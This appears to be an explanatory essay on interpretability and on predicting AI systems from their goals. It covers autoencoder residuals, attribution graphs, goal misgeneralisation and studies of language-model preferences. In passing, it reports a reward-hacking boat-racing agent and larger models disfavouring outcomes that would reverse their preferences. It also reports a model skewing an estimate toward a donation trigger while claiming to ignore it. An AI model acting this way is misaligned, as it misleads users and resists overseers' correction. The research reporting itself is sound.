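Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the unexplained part in models from Google and Meta. They tried to predict an autoencoder's error using only weighted sums of the numbers in the original activity x. If the autoencoder had simply missed some directions, such a linear formula should recover much of the missing part. It predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and the formula usually accounted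 for 70 to 95% of the variation in size.

In the middle layers, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features left less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each half of the error separately. These left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear half were slightly harder to interpret. The differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear half contains fewer undiscovered features.

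Adding either half of the error back to the reconstruction improved the network's predictions roughly in proportion to that half's size, so the error isn't harmless noise. A better method of choosing which features to activate cut the total error by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

### Why a high score can mislead

A few enormous values can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. These values are often nearly the same whatever the input. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets an almost perfect score for variance explained, however badly it reconstructs the rest.

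Autoencoders trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The two figures are consistent because the variance outside that direction was only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of 0.11% is about 0.04%. Across the models tested, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%. Removing that direction before training the autoencoders and restoring it afterwards cut the remaining error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the others.

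Better reconstruction also does not always mean better performance. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that reproduced less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the network's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), treats the predictable part of the error and the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula as different properties, so one can't add such figures together or use one to estimate the other.

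### Attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity at one point but not how one feature leads to another. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates a computation by using a few active features to predict the output of one of a transformer's multilayer perceptrons from that perceptron's input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a version in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.

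"Circuit Tracing" (2025) replaced every multilayer perceptron in an 18-layer language model with transcoder features, 10 million in all. The reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features. The modified 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with at most 80% confidence.

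To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error node at every layer, which contains the activity that the features failed to reproduce. The corrected model gives exactly the original output only because of these nodes. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with arrows showing how strongly each feature or error node contributes to later features and to the output. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a researcher who traces an influence back to one cannot trace it any further.

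Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of paths from prompt to output that pass only through features. In one representative graph by Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

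The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of two-step paths and 41% of four-step paths would avoid error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer produce longer paths because a concept that persists through several layers needs a new feature in each.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

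Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one unsuccessful attempt, they studied Claude's refusal of a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

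Error nodes also understate how much is missing, because the graphs take the network's attention patterns as given. When Claude picked 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter next to the right answer, but not how it had recognised that answer. The replacement model may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

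### Results from 2026

Open versions of these tools achieve higher scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8, completeness of 0.95 and 70 to 80% of the variance explained for GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights. Researchers have also begun to replace attention. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), sparse replacements for attention and the multilayer perceptrons explained more than 60% of the variance throughout the network.

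The replacements can lose visible detail. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 multilayer perceptrons in an image generator and compared the resulting pictures with the originals for 512 prompts. Composition, object placement and style survived, but textures, small objects and sharp edges often changed.

In the most complete attempt of the year, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided up a network's weights instead of its activity. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, including the matrices for attention, into 38,912 simple pieces that nearly add up to the original weights. They trained the pieces so that each token would need only a few of them, about 205 on average, and so that removing any combination of the others would do little harm.

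With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When the researchers kept only the pieces they had identified as necessary for each token, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%, depending on the cut-off. Gao and colleagues got a similar figure, 10%, although they had replaced only one layer. The comparison is loose because the two networks differ greatly in size and training.

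The pieces marked as unnecessary were not always safe to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of removals. After 20 rounds of searching, the model's text still made some sense, but after 160 its predictions were very far from the original's. They argue that a good explanation needn't withstand every such attack, but it is unclear how much it should withstand.

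### Modular addition

Small networks make it easier to judge whether an explanation is complete. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did modular addition on a "clock" with 113 positions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the network's method as an example of an unfamiliar strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

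The network represents each number as an angle on several circles, by its cosine and sine. It then combines the angles for a and b using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w sets how fast the angle increases on a given circle. Each possible answer c gets a score that is a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). Every term is largest when c is the right answer. One circle would give neighbouring answers almost the same score, but several circles together separate them.

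Nanda and colleagues found the necessary products of sines and cosines in the output of the multilayer perceptron, but did not explain how its units produced them. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that some networks solve the problem with the "Clock" algorithm, some with a different one called "Pizza", and others with more complicated procedures. A Pizza network averages the points for a and b instead of adding their angles.

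In late 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained the remaining layer in Pizza networks. They showed that each unit acts like one rectangle in a set approximating the area under a curve, and that the total area gives the trigonometric function the algorithm needs. The layer had looked like dozens of unrelated units, but this gives it a short description. Part of the mismatch between that description and the real layer comes from approximating a smooth curve with a limited number of rectangles.

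### AlgZoo

Modular addition has a neat mathematical structure, which may make it unusually easy to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of other tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, described in *AlgZoo*. ARC's researchers had spent the most time on networks that read a list of random numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

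| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---|:---:|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete | 99% |

The smallest network has two internal units and takes two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. The difference between the network's two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and both coefficients are positive. The coefficients depend on which of six regions of the input plane the inputs fall in. In four of them, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. The wrong answers lie in thin wedges that make up about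 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

The analysis also led to a perfect network with weights of 1 and −1. It computes x₁ − x₀ and checks the sign, which the trained network does only approximately.

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether such an explanation is complete. The method adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first counts the facts about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been otherwise. For example, checking whether a weight is positive adds one bit. The second is how surprising the network's performance still is to someone who knows the explanation. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Roughly, if only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would do as well, training supplied 40 bits.

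For the smallest network, the explanation relies on the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four, which account for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4 bits, and the near-equality in the other two regions adds 11 bits each, for a total of 40. The explanation leaves almost no surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, but has no exact figure.

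The region-by-region method becomes impractical for larger networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. They could then estimate the network's accuracy about as efficiently as random sampling does, though they were less sure that their understanding was complete.

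The network with 432 weights has 16 units, and ARC found roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Others combine such running maximums to find the largest number when one particular item is left out. These maximums are useful because the smallest of them is the second-largest number in the list. Leaving out an item changes the maximum only if that item was the largest. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives 5, and leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC built a network by hand that uses all ten of these maximums, but it needs 22 units, and most of the trained network's units don't match any of them.

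The other eleven units have many more connections. ARC's analysis also ignores small approximation errors, which matter more as the calculation continues. The researchers therefore couldn't turn what they knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. They challenged others to produce one that matches random sampling for the same amount of computation, and said doing so for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

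One reader soon found that the combined activity of four units closely followed a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation overall, but closer to 95% in some cases. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that when the largest number comes first, a different set of units switches off for each possible gap between it and the second-largest. Once we know which units are off at each step, the remaining calculation is linear and much easier to analyse.

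Neither result met ARC's challenge. The formula fits the observed activity but doesn't explain how the weights produce it. To meet ARC's standard, someone would have to deduce patterns in that activity from the weights and use them to calculate the network's accuracy.

### Missing structure, memorised facts or faulty tools

A residual may consist of structure that nobody has found yet. The unexplained layer in modular addition turned out to be an example, and the linear part of Engels and colleagues' dark matter shrinks as autoencoders grow. The unexplained part of the 432-weight network is probably undiscovered structure too. ARC studied the weights directly, so it isn't an error from a sparse autoencoder, and lists of random numbers contain no facts to memorise. The missing structure need not be elegant, because the trained network is less accurate than the hand-built one, and a complete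 account would also have to cover the approximations that cause its mistakes.

In large language models, much of the residual could instead be memorised facts, such as Lillicrap and Kording's about balloons, which no short explanation could cover. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error, as one would expect if they had stored more facts. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* notes that error nodes matter most for complex, rare or unusual prompts.

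The number of features is weak evidence for this because it depends on the method. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that made Claude say "during", but none was active for all twelve of their test prompts. The transcoder had split the idea into narrower features, and larger transcoders split ideas further. The survey reports that the number of transcoder features in use grew with the number available, while the number of weight pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' method stayed nearly constant. A network can also fit its training labels without learning the rule behind them. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* works out how a small transformer labelled its inputs but does not recover the original rule, and argues that the network never learned it.

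The best evidence that the tools themselves create error comes from artificial data whose content is known. In a test the survey describes, Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known directions and nothing else. Two common kinds of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. The data contained no non-sparse structure that could account for the unexplained third. Another kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same sort of data.

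Explanations can also differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained pairs of autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activity from different random starts. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no match in the other. After they removed the dominant direction, most of the important features matched, so the method had caused most of the disagreement.

The floor in the error may have a geometric cause. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activity from straight directions, but the activity may lie on a curved surface, which a few such directions can only approximate. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this on 150 artificial surfaces and found that greater curvature left more error at the largest autoencoder size they tried. In Google's Gemma 2 models, layers with more curved and higher-dimensional activity also tended to have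 higher floors, although the team could estimate a floor for only six layers in each model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a related limit. If variation is spread evenly over m independent directions, an autoencoder with k active features captures at most about (k log m)/m of it. With ten active features and a thousand directions, that is about 7%. A description that allowed curves or many small contributions might capture much more.

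These explanations lead to different testable predictions. If the residual is mostly undiscovered structure, better methods should keep reducing it, and the structure they find should also hold for new inputs. If it is mostly memorised facts, adding a known number of arbitrary facts to the training data should increase the residual by a predictable amount, and removing the residual from the network should harm rare knowledge more than general skills. If the tools are at fault, unrelated methods should leave different residuals in the same network. Engels and colleagues found that large autoencoders perform poorly on the same tokens as small ones, but this doesn't show whether the tools are at fault, because both are the same kind of tool.

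The current floor is probably largely a product of the method, since researchers can produce similar errors in data they know to be simple. Nobody can yet say how much of a language model's whole residual comes from each of the three causes.

### Whether a residual shows irreducibility

None of these residuals shows that a network is computationally irreducible. Memorised facts make an explanation long, but they can be quick to look up, like a record of coin tosses. An error created by a tool is not evidence of how much computation the network's behaviour requires. Even for the unexplained network with 432 weights, random sampling quickly gives the accuracy.

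Even if an explanation accounted for all of a network's behaviour, it wouldn't show that the network is reducible. Rule 30's update rule fully determines its behaviour, yet nobody knows a shortcut for computing a distant cell in the middle column. To show that a network was irreducible, researchers would need a lower bound on the computation required to answer a particular question, such as what an AI agent will have written after 10,000 tokens.

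## Can a system be explained by what it was optimised for?

Knowing a system's goal can be a shortcut because it may let us predict where the system will end up without predicting how it will get there. Jenner noted that people can know AlphaZero will beat a weak chess player without knowing which moves it will make. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does.

Predicting who will win a chess game takes little computation. Players have Elo ratings based on their past results, and a player rated d points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 99% for a gap of 800 points. If the only question is who will win, this formula replaces a search through a huge number of positions.

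An objective-based explanation explains a system's behaviour by the goal it was optimised for or appears to pursue. "Its designers optimised it to win, and it is much stronger than its opponent" is a good explanation of why a chess program won, but a poor one of why it moved its queen on move 21, because it applies equally well to every other move.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what the computer will do from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This covers everything the machine might do, including what happens if it overheats, but it requires following an enormous number of electrical events for every move.

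Someone who takes the design stance ignores the electronics and works out what the program's instructions will produce. This takes much less work than tracing the electronics, and it gives the exact move, but only if the hardware is working properly. It may still take as much computation as running the program.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and predicts that it will choose a good move. This takes the least work. Usually they can predict only the result of the game, but they can also predict the move when one is clearly best, such as the only escape from checkmate. The method fails if the program plays badly. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict any other way.

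Dennett counts a system as having goals and beliefs if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. As *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) explains, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that beliefs and desires are real internal states that cause actions. Who is right doesn't matter for predicting a chess result, but it matters more in unfamiliar conditions, where a goal that merely summarises past behaviour may stop predicting what the system does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* looked for Fodor's kind of internal state in language models that write code. It found that certain attention heads together carry a lot of information about what the model is about to do next, though this is still far from a lasting goal.

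### When a goal is enough

A goal predicts the outcome only if the system is good enough at reaching it. We can predict little about a game from knowing that a beginner wants to win, and when two equally strong programs play each other, we can't predict the winner from their goals. The system needn't be perfect, however. AlphaZero probably makes some mistakes, but it is close enough to optimal to beat any amateur.

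The observer also has to know the system's goal, since an equally capable program optimised to lose would give its pieces away. The situation must also resemble the ones the system was optimised for. If pawns could move backwards, a program trained on ordinary chess might play poorly, and its old rating would no longer indicate how well it plays.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If nobody knows a system's goal, one can try to infer it from the system's behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns a high reward, while in the inverse version an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then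 equally good.

More observations can remove some of this ambiguity. Someone who goes to a café every morning may want coffee or company, and an observer could find out which by watching what happens when the café is empty. But this test assumes that the person acts sensibly on their wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing very well.

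Armstrong and Mindermann argue that far-fetched theories of what an agent wants are no more complicated than realistic ones, if complexity is measured by description length, so simplicity can't rule them out. Any pair of planner and reward that reproduces the behaviour must contain nearly all the information in the behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. In another, it gets a reward for doing whatever it does. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is probably longer than either.

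Reversing both the goals and the decision-making in a realistic account of a person also adds almost nothing to its length. A person who wants to be healthy and acts fairly sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants to be ill and makes the opposite of sensible choices. An observer who mistook the first person for the second would try to help by making them ill.

The argument depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure length, because one can invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. It also applies only to evidence from behaviour. People usually agree about each other's goals because they share assumptions about how people think, and they can't get those assumptions from the behaviour alone. Researchers can make such assumptions too. For instance, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for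 particular kinds of error, such as planning only a few steps ahead or repeating earlier choices.

Experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer could see everything, design any test environment, and rely on the agent to pursue its goal perfectly in every one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

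### Learning a different goal

A trained system can learn to pursue something other than its training objective if the two happened to go together during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it means that developers who know the objective may still need to infer the system's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. Every training level was different, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

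The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Throughout training, moving right had worked as well as seeking the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

More training levels of the same kind don't prevent this. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and reports the same failure. Varying the coin's position does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In a replication by *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with the coin's position varied only within the last fifth.

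Even the new goal was ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a single goal can't describe the whole system.

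In a separate maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. No one could have predicted this from the training objective, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to test whether a goal explains a system's behaviour. They compare how probable the behaviour is if the system pursues some goal with how probable it is if the system follows an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, one program kept going to its old target after the target had moved. Its path was millions of times more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following a fixed rule. The fixed rule was the better fit for another program, which had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of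 possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

### Preferences in language models

Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people or other programs rate highly, so the models don't have one simple objective like winning at chess. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the models' preferences, meaning their stable tendencies to choose one thing over another.

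Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, then swapped the order to cancel any bias towards one letter. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Since the answers varied, each outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

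Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

No utility function can fit a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The fitted utility function also predicted choices more accurately as models got larger. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

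Some of the results were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Critics doubt how much such rankings reveal. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that questions with only two permitted answers mix genuine preferences with other influences. Such questions don't let a model express indifference, for example. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, cite a study by Mikaelson and colleagues in which most models showed no unified set of preferences on trade-offs relevant to AI systems, such as being shut down. The same model can also play characters with radically different preferences (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*), so a utility function may describe a character instead of the whole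 network.

It is also easier to rank options consistently than to assign them consistent values. If someone values a mug at $10 and a lamp at $25, then an extra $15 should make up for getting the mug instead of the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that models' estimates of a user's preferences often break this kind of rule. They did not ask about the models' own preferences.

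### Do inferred preferences predict anything new?

A better test of an inferred goal is whether it predicts a different kind of behaviour from the one used to infer it. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ranked 72 entities by how much each of five leading models preferred them, then observed the models in separate conversations. The rankings predicted which entity a model would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low.

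The rankings predicted the quality of the models' work much less well. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for one of the entities, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. On complex tasks that required a series of actions, no model showed an effect.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, got a similar result with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The researchers then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been offered preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

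The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The outcomes also affected their work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their texts beat those written with no outcome on offer only 40.5% of the time. But an unlikely prize from an imaginary sponsor may be a weak incentive. In the discussion *do llms have desires*, one of the researchers acknowledged that it is hard to make such tasks realistic without hinting at the behaviour being tested.

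Other experiments did find an influence on the content of answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, adding that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its figure until it reached 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the donation. Most models showed some bias of this kind.

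In several of these tests, Betley and colleagues inferred a model's values from the same bias that the values were supposed to explain, so the explanation predicts nothing new. In one test that avoids this problem, they asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in separate conversations, asked them to pick one of two activities at random. Many models more often picked the activity they had rated higher. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts somewhat with the other results on effort.

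Inferred goals seem to work better for narrow decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked language models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether they would diagnose it. They then calculated how bad a missed case would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for the decisions to make sense. If a missed case is nine times as bad, a model should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 10%. The models were fairly consistent, and the relative harms inferred from their decisions described their behaviour much better than the ones they gave when asked directly.

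More capable models may be easier to predict in this way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to some questions to predict their decisions on others, and found that predictions for more capable models required less information specific to each setting. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But many of these preferences, such as avoiding tedious work, don't follow from any training objective, so someone who knew only what the developers had optimised for would not have predicted them.

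### What a goal leaves open

Knowing a capable system's goal is most useful for predicting what it will achieve and what it will work against. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will prevent a threatened checkmate if it can, without knowing how it will do so. For the same reason, researchers worry about AI systems whose goals conflict with being switched off or changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which their preferences would be reversed. They add that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence about resistance, because they predict effort poorly.

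Knowing a system's goal is much less help in predicting side effects, because the system may sacrifice anything the objective leaves out. A chess program will give up its queen if that helps it win. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which never finished the course because it could score more points by crashing around in circles. People who thought its goal was to win the race would have predicted the wrong behaviour, and even those who knew the goal was points would probably not have foreseen the circles.

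### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Explaining how a chess program wins requires a description more detailed than its goal but simpler than its full calculations. Human chess concepts can provide part of that description. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of these concepts correspond to patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. But human concepts may not be enough. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another chess network, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers.

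Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. They searched for directions in the network's activity that were more strongly present at every step of the chosen line than in the rejected lines, and treated each one as a possible concept.

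To filter these directions, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one concept and tested it on new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the network's activity on human games could account for them at least as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

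| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Their results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated to the same square. Several moves later, it could sacrifice its queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The pawn move's role in the sacrifice explains the strange bishop move in a way that "it was trying to win" does not.

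The study was small and had no comparison group that studied other strong moves. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising ideas, although players at their level already do that. Schut and colleagues also had trouble describing the concepts. They described one as using tactical threats to improve the placement of pieces, but warned that this may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two afterwards.

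## Why might learned and engineered systems be mostly reducible?

Grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, though nothing in its training required those ideas to be learnable. One possible reason is that shortcuts are easier to find for systems selected to do something well than for arbitrary programs. Wolfram discovered Rule 30 by listing simple programs and running them all, whereas engineers, training and natural selection keep only what works. There are several arguments that such systems should be mostly reducible, but most prove something weaker.

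### Systems made of stable parts

The oldest argument comes from the economist Herbert Simon. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches from 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the watch Tempus is working on falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when the phone rings he loses only the unit he is working on.

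Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000043. Hora must complete 111 units per watch, but each attempt at a unit succeeds about nine times out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs 4,000 times as long as Hora. According to a set of MIT course questions, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out that Simon's calculation is invalid, although its answer is off by only a factor of two. The standard formula for a run of successes gives an average of 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and about 1,200 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000.

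Simon concluded that most complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts, because those are the ones that have had time to evolve. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part then behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on the total or average behavior of the others.

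His example is an insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one temperature per room is enough to predict later temperatures, so a building with 100 rooms of ten cubicles each requires tracking 100 temperatures instead of 1,000. This is coarse-graining, and the strength of the connections determines which summary works.

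The watchmaker parable explains how a complex system can form, but not how it behaves afterwards. The travelling patterns in Rule 110 are also stable parts, yet Cook showed that their collisions can carry out any computation. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, adds that real systems have connections that cut across their hierarchies. According to the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, Simon allowed that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, nearly decomposable systems may seem common partly because they are the ones scientists can study.

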